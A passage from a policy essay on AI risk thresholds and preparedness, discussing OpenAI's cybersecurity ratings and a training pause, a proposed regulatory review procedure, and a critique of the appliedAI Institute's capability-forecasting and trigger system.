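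OpenAI's two-week training pause in August followed the attack on Hugging Face, so the cyber threshold does not fully explain it. As advocates of structured review would expect, the attack prompted a substantial response even though nobody had written such an incident into a rule.

The case also shows the lead-time problem in practice. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical, on 5 February. The Critical rating followed about seven months later. A government that needed 12 months to prepare and used the High rating as its trigger would have been ready about five months too late.

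Both cases support RAND's doubts about fixing a response years ahead, at least when the company bound by a rule can change it. They also expose a weakness of review, since the company under commercial pressure usually conducts it. A regulator could combine the two approaches by making the procedure mandatory and leaving the final decision open. For example, when a model crosses a threshold, access could stay restricted until a named official who can see the evidence publishes a decision, which would be due within 30 days. The official could respond to circumstances, but failing to decide would leave the model restricted instead of allowing its release.

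### A monitoring system in operation

The German appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* is a public attempt to run such a system. Version 1.0 dates from March 2026, and the Institute last updated the page on 6 August. It describes three paths for AI capability over 36 months and assigns a probability of 5% to a plateau, 50% to progress at the recent pace and 45% to an acceleration. The paths differ only in the speed of technical progress and together cover every possibility, so it makes sense for their probabilities to add up to 100%.

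The Institute tracks four drivers: new model designs, the reliability of agents, the automation of research, and robotics. Each driver has several signals, each with a current reading and a level of confidence. AI tools collect much of the material, and human experts review it. The Institute plans to scan for important events every month, update the probabilities every quarter and rewrite the whole document every year. If a trigger event occurs, it aims to review the evidence within two weeks, and it publishes an explanation if any probability moves by more than five percentage points.

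It also links the probabilities to 33 proposed measures. Some, such as reskilling platforms, are worth doing on every path, while others, such as emergency plans for mass displacement, are mainly for the accelerated one. A reader can therefore see which preparations would become more urgent if the 45% rose.

The system is more explicit than most, which makes its faults easy to find. A monthly news scan does not help much if nobody replaces the old figures, and several readings were out of date in August. The page still listed the time horizon as doubling about every seven months, though estimates from earlier in the year were closer to four. It also gave two figures for the 2026 investment of the largest American cloud companies, more than $600 billion in one place and more than $350 billion in another.

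The Institute would reconsider its probabilities if several laboratories reported that AI wrote most of their research code. This trigger had probably been met before the system started, since the Institute cites reports on the same page that AI already writes most of the code at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The 45% probability may already reflect this evidence, but then the trigger can give no further warning. If "research code" means something narrower than all code, the trigger needs to define it.

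The triggers are also lopsided. Five of the eight would raise the chance of an acceleration, two would raise the chance of a plateau, and the effect of the last depends on the circumstances. Breakthroughs and accidents happen on a particular day, but a slowdown is mainly an absence of events, so a list of events will tend to miss it. The Institute could add triggers with deadlines. For instance, it could agree to reconsider the 5% probability of a plateau if the top score on Epoch AI's index rose by less than five points in the 12 months to September 2027.
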